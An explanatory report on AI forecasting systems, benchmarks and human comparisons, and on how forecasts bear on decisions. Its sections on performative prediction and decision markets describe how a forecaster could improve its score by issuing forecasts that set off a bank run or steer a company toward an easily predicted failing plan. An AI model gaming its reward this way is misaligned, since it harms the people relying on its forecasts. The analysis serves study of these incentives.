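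The agent searches the stored pages through RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch (2026), RetroSearch first sends each query to today's Google. It then drops every result it has no stored copy of, has a language model write new summaries from the stored text, and returns the list in Google's format. The agent can read only old pages, but today's Google has chosen and ordered them. If Google now ranks an article about the Nigerian talks highly because the talks succeeded, the ranking gives the agent a hint of that outcome. Time Portal searches its own index, which avoids this particular leak.

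Epochal and FutureSearch differ most in which part of the system they change in response to results. Epochal is supposed to use the outcomes of past events to update its model's weights. FutureSearch's engineers change the scaffold, run it on the whole benchmark and keep the change if the score improves. None of the techniques in FutureSearch's published account alters a model's weights. FutureSearch says a run on 1,907 questions takes hours and costs about $2,000, whereas a live tournament takes months to show whether a change helped.

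Engineers who develop a forecaster this way can mistake luck for improvement. If they try 20 changes that make no real difference, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.003, about what FutureSearch gets with 1,400 questions, the change that scores best will on average seem to improve the score by more than 0.005. Liptay and colleagues' best forecaster beat the best single agent by 0.011, and they acknowledge that it may be overfitted to the questions. FutureSearch therefore checks its forecaster in live tournaments run by others, where it has placed near the top.

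The benchmark also goes out of date as newer models' training data comes to include the answers. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, seemed to have information that nobody had in October 2025. The third edition has grown to 2,386 questions, asked as of dates in April and May 2026. On these, FutureSearch's own forecaster scored 0.116 and the best single agent, running on Claude Opus 5, scored 0.120. FutureSearch sells its forecaster and ran this test itself. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page takes its results from FutureSearch, so it isn't an independent check.

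### Past scores and live scores

Testing agents on past questions is useful only if those that do well also do well on new ones. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) reported that forecasts made using stored web pages gave results comparable to those made using the live web before the answers were known. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found the same for research tasks that involve no forecasting. FutureSearch also says that agents rank similarly on past and live questions.

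Checking that agents rank in a similar order in a replay and live is a looser test than the one Epochal used. A leak that helped every agent equally could make them all do better in the replay than they did live without changing their order. Epochal compared the errors question by question, which would reveal more, though not every kind of leak.

Liptay and colleagues also say that agents were more accurate on the stored web than on the live web, and take this as support for their method, but the live forecasts came from an older model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the research from the live web, with the detailed advice, it scored 0.129, better than any single agent on the stored web. In the fairest comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro had simple instructions both times, and scored 0.143 when it searched the stored web and 0.141 when it read the live research. This suggests that using the stored web makes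 an agent only slightly less accurate, though another model had done the live research.

### Mantic

Mantic is a British start-up co-founded by the former Google DeepMind researcher Toby Shevlane. It says its system splits a question into jobs and gives each to a model that does that job well, choosing among models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others. The system does the research first, and a separate prediction stage turns it into probabilities. Mantic has also trained an open model's weights on questions with known answers, so its approach is somewhere between FutureSearch's and Epochal's.

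This description comes from Mantic, which has a commercial interest in it, but others have scored Mantic's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that Mantic's bot finished in the top ten of the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a live contest open to people and machines, and was in the top ten again partway through the summer.

### Models that take in only numbers

Companies were forecasting sales and electricity demand long before language models existed, and the newest tools for this work are *time-series models*. Two of the best known are TimesFM, from Google, and TimeGPT, from the software company Nixtla. They take a list of numbers measured at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales, and predict the next numbers in the list, usually with a range around each.

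TimesFM works much like a language model, with blocks of numbers in place of words. Google trained it on about 100 billion data points, many of them counts of web searches and Wikipedia page visits. The original version takes up to 512 past values, in blocks of 32, and predicts the next 128 in one step. Given three weeks of hourly electricity demand, it can forecast the next five days without training on that grid. Nixtla's TimeGPT can also take in related information, such as prices or holiday dates. Nixtla reported that TimeGPT was among the best methods on more than 300,000 series, but Nixtla sells the model and ran the test itself.

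These models do well when past patterns repeat. Electricity demand, for example, rises every morning and falls every night, and one year of hourly records contains 8,760 data points. Developers can also test a model immediately by hiding the last week of a series and comparing the forecast with what happened.

Time-series models have almost no data to work with when they forecast a one-off political event. Someone could record Nigeria's university strikes as a 1 for each month with a strike and a 0 for each month without one, and a model might extract a rough base rate. But it couldn't use the union president's warning, the progress in the talks or the rule that excluded the current strike. Alur and colleagues give a similar example from the property market, where a model can predict a building's value from recent sales nearby but will miss a news report that the building next door has started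 to tilt.

The two kinds of forecasting overlap. For example, Bosse and colleagues asked whether coal would supply at least 16% of US electricity in October 2025. A time-series model can estimate a probability distribution for coal's share, which gives the probability that it will be 16% or more. A forecasting agent could run such a model as one of its tools. Language models may also be catching up at forecasting numbers. *TFRBench* (2026) found that structured reasoning made them competitive with specialised models on ten datasets from five fields.

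### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What it learns from | Time to feedback | What it has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochal's plan | Outcomes of past events, which change the model's weights | Minutes, if it works as planned | A faithful replay of recent questions, but no forecasting model |
| FutureSearch | A lab's general training, plus engineers' tests on past questions | Hours | A small lead over single agents on its own benchmark, and high places in live tournaments |
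| Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster | A lab's general training, plus tests of each stage | Immediate on past questions, days on the live markets it tested | Measured gains from search, averaging and calibration |
| Mantic | Several labs' models, plus some training on outcomes | Immediate on past questions, months in tournaments | Repeated top-ten places in a live contest |
| TimesFM and TimeGPT | Billions of past measurements | Immediate | Good forecasts of regular series, but not of one-off events |

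These approaches can be combined. If Epochal trains a good forecasting model, Epochal could still split questions, search, average several runs and adjust the result. FutureSearch could also use that model in its own scaffold. Epochal's model should therefore be compared with the best general model in the same scaffold, on the same new questions. Otherwise, a lead could come from better search or more averaging, neither of which requires thirty years of history.

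## Forecasting benchmarks and how AI compares with people

Several public benchmarks score AI forecasters on events that are still undecided. Their results consistently show that AI has improved greatly since 2024 and that the best systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. The top systems often differ between benchmarks because each uses different questions, scoring methods and human comparison groups.

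| Benchmark | Questions | How far ahead | What earns a good score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 500 per round, half from markets and forecasting sites, half from databases | A week to ten years | Accuracy, adjusted for difficulty | Superforecasters and the public, both from 2024 |
| FutureEval | 297 in spring 2026: yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric | Weeks to a few months | Beating the other entrants | Ten professionals, on a third of the questions |
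| Metaculus Cup | About 50 per season | Weeks to a few months | Beating the other entrants | Anyone who enters |
| Prophet Arena | Live markets on Kalshi | Whatever deadline the market has | Accuracy, or profit from simulated bets | The market price |
| FutureX | Weekly sets drawn from 195 websites | Short | Right answers, with more weight on hard questions | None in the ranking below |

### ForecastBench

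Half of ForecastBench's questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program generates the other half from databases, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. Entrants give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each database question, one per deadline.

Entrants join at different times and so answer different questions, some of them much harder than others. ForecastBench therefore adjusts the scores. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price *m* on the day the forecast was due from the Brier score of the forecast *p*:

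$$d=(p-o)^2-(m-o)^2$$

If the market price is 80%, the forecast is 90% and the event happens, *d* is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. Database questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

Since March 2026 the ranking has shown a Brier Index, on which higher is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. For market questions, the index is

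$$100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\bar d+C}\right)$$

where d̄ is the forecaster's average *d*, and *C* is the market's own average Brier score. *C* changes as more questions are decided, so index scores from different dates aren't comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier.

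Those forecasts came from 39 superforecasters on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their database forecasts had outcomes. The two groups count equally towards the overall score, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a database forecast.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. The test therefore couldn't detect a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove there is none, and the institute notes that the margins of error are wide.

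AI does best on the database questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list covering only these questions. The institute thinks database questions suit language models, which can look up a lot of data and work out base rates quickly. Market questions more often concern one-off events, so it was a bigger surprise when Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on those too. By August it led them 76.6 to 75.6.

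The AI systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions, though. ForecastBench compares them by how much each group beat the prediction-market prices of its own time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin now takes more skill, so the comparison underrates the AI systems relative to the superforecasters. If markets have become less accurate, it overrates them. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would remove much of this doubt.

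### Bots against professionals

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. In each season of its FutureEval tournament that includes people, ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots at about the same time. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the January to April 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots competed and the Pros answered 99 of the same questions.

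Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only questions that the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones. It combines the ten bots' forecasts into one, does the same for the Pros, and compares the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

$$100\times(\ln p_{\text{bots}}-\ln p_{\text{Pros}})$$

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score −15. Metaculus calls this a head-to-head score. It also ranks individuals by peer scores, which compare each entrant with all the others in the same way.

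Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score for every season with a Pro team:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

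If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%.

The bots seemed to fall further behind in early 2025 because Metaculus had just added multiple-choice and numeric questions, which they handled badly. The bot team then improved on all three question types, so easier formats don't explain the recovery. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, its score rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple choice, and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric questions. The 2026 scores for multiple choice and numeric questions are based on only 9 and 21 questions, respectively.

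The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. The p-value implies a 95% interval from a Pro lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6 points. A 20-point deficit like the one in 2025 is very unlikely, but a real lead of 3 or 4 points for either side would fit the data.

People still do better as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, but in summer only four did. As a team, the bots nearly matched the Pros because combining forecasts seems to help bots more. Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undoes the benefit, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

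### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots together. A new season starts every few months, and anyone can enter. Entrants can revise their forecasts until a question closes, and whoever earns the most points wins.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the Cup. AFP reported the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

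De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because of how much research the bots can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Even so, he regards contests like the Cup as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

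The Cup has about fifty questions, so luck has a large influence on who wins. Partway through the summer, only four of the spring's top ten, two people and two bots, were in the top ten again. FutureSearch puts little weight on comparisons over a few dozen questions, because at that size almost any two competent systems are statistically tied. The September result is good evidence that bots are among the best entrants, but weak evidence that they are better than the people ranked just below them.

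The next Cup is already under way. It runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new questions every week.

### Prophet Arena and FutureX

Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi. According to accelxr, it gives every model the same news and market data, so a better search engine can't raise a model's score. It therefore tests how well a model weighs evidence, but it is a poor test of forecasting agents because they have to find their own evidence.

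It ranks models both by Brier score and by average return on simulated bets against the market, and the two rankings differ. Suppose a contract that pays one dollar if a team wins costs 10 cents, and the team's true chance is 15%. One model forecasts 10% and another forecasts 20%. Both are off by 5 points, so both have an expected Brier score of 0.13. But the first model doesn't bet, because its forecast matches the price. The second buys the contract, which pays 15 cents on average, for an average profit of 50% before fees. According to accelxr, some models with mediocre accuracy earned high returns in this way on upsets in sport.

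Simulated returns reward a model for forecasting better than the market, which is closer to what a trader wants. But they are noisier than Brier scores, because the second model loses its whole stake 85% of the time.

FutureX covers politics, economics, sport and technology. Its questions go well beyond yes or no, and might require an agent to predict the order of next week's music chart or the closing price of a share. Guessing rarely works on such questions, so they separate good systems from bad ones faster than yes-or-no questions do. Research skill also improves scores, because an agent that finds the latest chart already has most of the answer.

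FutureX sorts its questions into four levels of difficulty, which make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score, from easiest to hardest. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists several agents built on the same model, GPT-5.4. The best, Milkyway, scored 60.9 overall, and Flash-Searcher scored 45.3. On the hardest level, Milkyway scored 45.9, slightly below another agent, MiroFlow, which scored 46.8.

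### General models and purpose-built agents

The FutureX scores differ by more than 15 points even though the underlying model is the same. Ranking models and ranking complete systems can therefore give opposite impressions of how good AI is at forecasting.

Metaculus has a seasonal tournament open to any bot and a running leaderboard that compares general models with its Pro forecasters. It also enters its own simple bots in the tournament, each combining a general model with a news search and a prompt that has hardly changed since 2024. One came first in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second the next quarter. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. Bots built by specialists had overtaken them, although the general models had not got worse.

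The Cup shows the same gap. In spring 2026, when Preseen's bot came third, a simple bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants. Most entrants answered only a few questions, so a better comparison is with the 54 who, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot was 33rd in that group too. Part of the gap probably comes from the model, which wasn't the newest available.

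In November 2026 Alexander estimated that general models were only about six months behind the specialised agents and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

The scoring rules can also give a good agent a low rank. FutureEval ranks bots by total score to stop a bot from winning with a few lucky answers. In spring, FutureSearch's bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions and came 41st. Partway through the summer season, FutureSearch reported that its bot was first of 163.

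### Who saw the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus reports that without this price, the benchmark's own simple models score 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they score 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would get by copying the price.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, suspects that leading AI systems mostly repackage prediction-market prices. Its main evidence, in *Not So Fast*, is that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found anonymous entries that stayed within half a percentage point of the price on up to 67% of questions. Some of this agreement would occur without copying, because half of all the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster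 would agree with most of those. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was about right.

Copying the market price can't explain a score better than the market's. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with average Brier scores lower by 0.022 and 0.017. Neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for the 527 forecasters Dominus tested. Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it was already at the top of the same ranking.

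Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster provides better evidence that AI can make a market's forecasts more accurate. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, it scored 0.126 (lower is better) and the market scored 0.111. A combination of the two scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts must have reflected some information or judgement that the traders lacked.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper's AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a little over 90%, and the Fed did cut rates. But if the market's probability was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier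 score on that question would be only 0.006 better. The Fed makes about eight such decisions a year, far too few to establish who forecasts them better.

### Short deadlines and lone forecasters

Nearly all the results from these benchmarks are for forecasts of the next few weeks or months. FutureEval's spring questions all had answers by May. ForecastBench includes questions about events years away, but the questions decided so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Its first ten-year questions won't have answers until 2034.

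The ranking of forecasting systems can depend on how far ahead they predict, even when they use the same model. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two scaffolds on past questions. The two were equally accurate at 30 days ahead, but at 60 days FutureSearch's own scaffold scored about 0.145 and Anthropic's scored a worse 0.154, apparently because Anthropic's made a few much larger mistakes.

Human scores depend on how people work together. The superforecasters on ForecastBench forecast mostly alone and had little chance to update. Good Judgment objects that its superforecasters normally work in teams, argue with one another and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Teamwork made forecasters in the Good Judgment Project more accurate, which is good evidence for the objection. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, so they get some of the benefit of averaging without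 any from discussion.

Comparisons with Metaculus's Pros don't show whether AI matches superforecasters either. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment says that Pros and superforecasters are different groups, and it invites the leading AI labs to a contest on the same questions, at the same time and with the same information. None had accepted. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its contest would be a better test than any of the comparisons above. Until somebody holds it, nobody can say whether AI matches superforecasters at their best.

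### "The AI Superforecasters Are Here"

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for AI in July 2026, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He had met the founder of a start-up whose bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

Alexander also put his own question to two AI forecasters, asking how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's agent answered 7% after five minutes and $8 of computing. Preseen's answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%. The agreement shows that the agents reason like a skilled person, but it doesn't show that any of the three forecasts is right.

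The profits are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, partly because people whose bots lost their first $35 are unlikely to talk about it at conferences. FutureSearch points out that profit also depends on things other than accuracy, such as the size and timing of each bet. Alexander himself suggests that a bot can earn far more than an equally accurate human because it can search hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes that a person wouldn't have time to find. The Kalshi bot already had few easy opportunities for profit left.

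For a more careful estimate, Alexander extended the trend on Metaculus's running leaderboard to July and added nine months' worth of progress to account for good scaffolding. This put the best AI systems at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, AI would catch up in about six months. Alexander concluded that bots were perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else.

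Good Judgment replied that month that the Pros had won every Metaculus contest by a large margin. That was true of most earlier seasons but not of the two in 2026, which support Alexander's November claim that AI forecasters equal the best human forecasters. The evidence that AI beats them comes mainly from the Cup, which had fifty questions.

Alexander has doubts about AI forecasts on less ordinary questions. He asked both agents how likely a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI was, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He didn't fully accept these figures, partly because forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single miss like this is weak evidence, but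 Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. None of the benchmarks would detect this weakness unless it included many questions about AI.

### What Epochal would have to beat

Epochal isn't listed as an entrant in any of these published results, and it has no forecasting model to enter. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so a secret test is possible. But entries must wait 50 days to join the main ranking, so even one submitted on the day Epochal launched couldn't appear there before 13 January 2027.

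The systems that matched top forecasters did not use Epochal's archive. Cassi's system combines several models with a search for recent news. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary list in July, uses both commercial models and models it trained itself. xAI, which Epochal's founders left early in 2026, had entries statistically tied with the superforecasters by July. Matching the best people would therefore show only that Epochal had caught up with these systems. To support its plan, Epochal needs a model that forecasts better than they do because of its training on the past.

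General models are also improving. If they keep gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, they will gain nearly 11 points in a year, about twice the lead that Alexander estimated for the Pros in July. A model that Epochal spends a year training will have to beat the general models available when training ends.

FutureEval could detect only a large advantage, because its summer comparison with the Pros had a margin of error of more than 6 points. FutureSearch needed about 1,800 shared questions to measure a lead of 0.010 in its score to within 0.003. ForecastBench can provide that many, but Epochal should forecast the benchmark's market questions without seeing the prices, since otherwise a good score could mostly reflect the traders' forecasts. Questions with deadlines a year or more away would suit Epochal's claims best, because a thirty-year archive contains many long developments,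 which are absent from a few months of Polymarket data, but the results would take at least that year to arrive.

Irreducible uncertainty may also leave little room for any forecaster to take the lead. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from *The Economist*, treats this as the key question. The near-tie between bots and Pros could mean that both are close to the limit of prediction, or that the bots are on their way past the Pros. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons, Epochal will have room to improve on them. If they stay level with the Pros while general models keep getting better at everything else, the uncertainty in the questions is probably what limits both groups.

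## From accurate forecasts to better decisions

Epochal wants its model to help people decide. According to 东方财富网, it argues that superhuman forecasting will reshape almost every industry because every decision is a prediction. Most decisions do contain predictions, but they also require someone to think of the options and judge which outcomes are better, and no archive can supply that judgment. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI asked how to vote forecasts the country under each candidate instead of naming one, which would still leave the voter to choose between those futures.

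### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), by the economists Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, contrasts deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so its owner needs to know only the chance of rain. A rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, which even a perfect weather forecast can't show.

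For umbrella decisions, a better forecast has value only if it changes what people do. Suppose a hospital can spend $10,000 on extra staff to avoid a $100,000 loss if a flu wave arrives. It should hire them whenever the chance of a wave is above 10%. If the true chance is 12%, correcting a forecast of 8% saves the hospital $2,000 on average (0.12 × $100,000 − $10,000), though it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. If the true chance is 70%, correcting a forecast of 60% improves the score more, by 0.01, but saves nothing because the hospital would have hired the staff anyway. Gardner argues in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that slightly better forecasts are worth a great deal in business. That is true of forecasts near a threshold like the hospital's, but a benchmark average doesn't show how many forecasts are.

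Many business decisions are meant to change the outcome being forecast. A company cuts its prices, for example, because it expects the cut to change its sales. For such decisions, the question "What will happen if we do X?" has two meanings. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome in the cases where X happens. A *causal forecast* compares what would happen to the same company with X and without it. The two agree if a coin toss decides who does X, but they can differ widely when people choose X for reasons that also affect the outcome.

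### The turnaround manager

Imagine 1,000 companies, 200 of them in financial trouble. Some hire a turnaround manager, who specialises in rescuing failing businesses. With invented numbers, this is how many have failed a year later:

| Condition at the start | Hired a manager | Of these, failed | Hired nobody | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
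| Healthy | 50 | 2 (4%) | 750 | 45 (6%) |
| All companies | 200 | 62 (31%) | 800 | 70 (9%) |

If the companies in each row are otherwise alike, the manager helps both kinds of company. Companies with a manager still fail more than three times as often as those without one (31% versus 9%), because most of them were already in trouble. A forecaster who gives a company that hires a manager a 31% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but a board that chose by comparing the two rates would reject a manager who would have helped.

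Write *F* for failure, *H* for hiring and *s* for the company's condition. The conditional and causal forecasts differ only in how they weight the two conditions:

$$P(F\mid H)=\sum_s P(F\mid H,s)\,P(s\mid H)=0.40\times0.75+0.04\times0.25=31\%$$

$$P(F\mid do(H))=\sum_s P(F\mid H,s)\,P(s)=0.40\times0.20+0.04\times0.80=11.2\%$$

The notation *do*(*H*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that every company hires a manager whatever its condition. If no company hired one, 14.8% would fail. Hiring a manager therefore lowers the risk of failure by 3.6 percentage points on average, and by 10 points for a company in trouble.

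Outcome rewards would teach a model to answer 31%, the misleading number. If the model knows only that a company has hired a manager, that answer has an expected Brier score of 0.214, while 11.2% has a worse score of 0.253.

A forecaster who also knows the company's condition can give the board the comparison it needs, 40% versus 50%. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest building causal forecasts this way, from many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no facts about a company have 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to forecast but easy for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

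The method fails if it omits a fact that influenced both the choice and the outcome. For example, boards might tend to hire a manager after a private warning from their bank, and no web page will record the warning. Including the wrong facts also distorts the result. If the forecaster compares only companies that cut the same number of jobs in the following year, the comparison leaves out whatever the manager achieved by cutting jobs.

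AI systems have struggled even with ordinary conditional forecasts. When the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on these than on plain questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea of a conditional forecast. The researchers told Alexander that they expected AI to improve gradually and that it was probably still behind the best superforecasters. They plan to have a better measurement within months.

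### Choices nobody made

An archive of the past records only what followed from the choices people made. If a company hired a turnaround manager in 2009, no page from 2010 shows how it would have done without one. A larger or more faithful archive wouldn't solve this problem, even if Epochal collected every page ever published. No one can grade a forecast about the option a board rejected either, so prediction markets on conditional questions have to refund bets when the condition isn't met.

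Researchers get around this by finding cases where the choice was close to random, such as a randomised trial or a vote that one side barely won. A model trained on the thousands of reports of such studies on the web may well have learned that turnaround managers, like surgeons, mostly see cases that are already serious. But an outcome reward doesn't test whether the model applies that knowledge, because the reward depends only on the observed outcome.

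Researchers can test causal forecasts directly in games. The institute is using Freeciv, the strategy game that also appears in its simulated benchmark. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to measure the decision's effect. Alexander suggests that the gap between plain and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in the world. That is a guess, and causal forecasting is easier in the game in one respect, because the game's files record everything that influenced a player's position.

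### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts *performative*. They give the example of a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a trusted AI publishes the chance that a certain kind of bank will fail this year. With no forecast, 4% of these banks would fail. A published forecast frightens some depositors into withdrawing their money, so a forecast of *p* raises the real chance to

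$$0.04+0.5p$$

The AI first forecasts the historical failure rate of 4%, and 6% of the banks fail. Its engineers retrain it on the new data, it forecasts 6%, and 7% fail. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome converge on 8%. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*, which means that the model is the best one for the world its own predictions produce. In this example, the stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, but publishing it has doubled the number of failures from the historical rate.

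Retraining settles here because each extra point of forecast adds only half a point of risk. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if outcomes respond mildly enough to the model and the scoring has a suitable mathematical shape. Otherwise it may never settle. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for several models that retrain at once. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that even when a model's influence is very strong, retraining tends towards the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect. For a bank, that might be the quality of its loans. But retraining takes several rounds, and a bank may fail in the first.

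Real bank runs are more abrupt. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 20% but all withdraw their money at 20% or above, which raises the chance of failure to 99%. Forecasts of 4% and 99% would then both be accurate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.038 and 0.010, and lower is better, so the forecaster scores better by setting off a run that almost certainly destroys the bank. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from *performative optimality*, which means the lowest possible error after accounting for the model's own influence. The 99% forecast is optimal in this sense.

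Advice to a company can create the same incentive, as Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose a company will choose whichever of two plans has the higher forecast. Plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 10%. An honest forecaster gets plan A chosen and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. One who gives A 5% and B 10% gets plan B chosen and has a better expected score, 0.09, because B's failure is easy to predict. Training on the results of customers' decisions would carry this risk, but training in Time Portal does not, since nothing a model says there changes what happened.

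A forecast can also prompt action that makes it wrong. If a model gives a famine an 80% chance and a government responds by shipping enough grain to prevent it, the model gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though its warning succeeded. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), a report on a conference session, judges forecasts by the harm they help to avoid. Epochal's outcome reward has no term for avoided harm.

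Replayed history can't teach a model about its own influence, because nobody in the past read its forecasts. In the example, a model trained on the archive would learn the 4% rate and be right in every replay. Its forecasts would become wrong only once depositors trusted them. The archive also contains other people's warnings. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and by the next morning customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. A model can learn from this that news can start a run. But how strongly depositors would react to a forecast from Epochal depends on how many of them believe it, and the archive can't contain that information before Epochal publishes forecasts.

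### When every trader has the same forecast

In financial markets, a forecast loses value as more people trade on it. Suppose a contract that pays one dollar costs 50 cents, and a model correctly puts the chance of a payout at 60%. If every purchase raises the price by a cent, the first buyer can expect a profit of 10 cents, the tenth a profit of 1 cent and the eleventh nothing. The start-up founder whose bot had done well on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that people with similar AIs had started to compete for the remaining profits.

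Stock markets show the same decline over decades. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 measures that published studies had found to predict share returns. After publication, the returns from trading on them were 58% lower than in the original studies. They were already 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, which suggests some of the patterns were luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had read the research.

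Epochal therefore couldn't sell the same trading advantage to a thousand hedge funds. Society might still gain, because prices would reflect the better forecast. One danger is that if most traders rely on one model, its mistakes move the price instead of cancelling out against other traders' mistakes.

Other uses of a forecast stay valuable when others have it too. A hospital that prepares for a flu wave is no worse off when another hospital does the same. The claim about "almost every industry" is more plausible for this kind of planning than for beating competitors.

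### How much foresight is left

The claim also requires that forecasts can be much better than people's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because businesses adopt new technology far more slowly than laboratories invent it. They also make a testable prediction, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams with simple software. They think irreducible uncertainty leaves very little room to outperform the best human forecasters in geopolitics, unlike chess, which they consider one of relatively few tasks where human limitations leave a lot of room.

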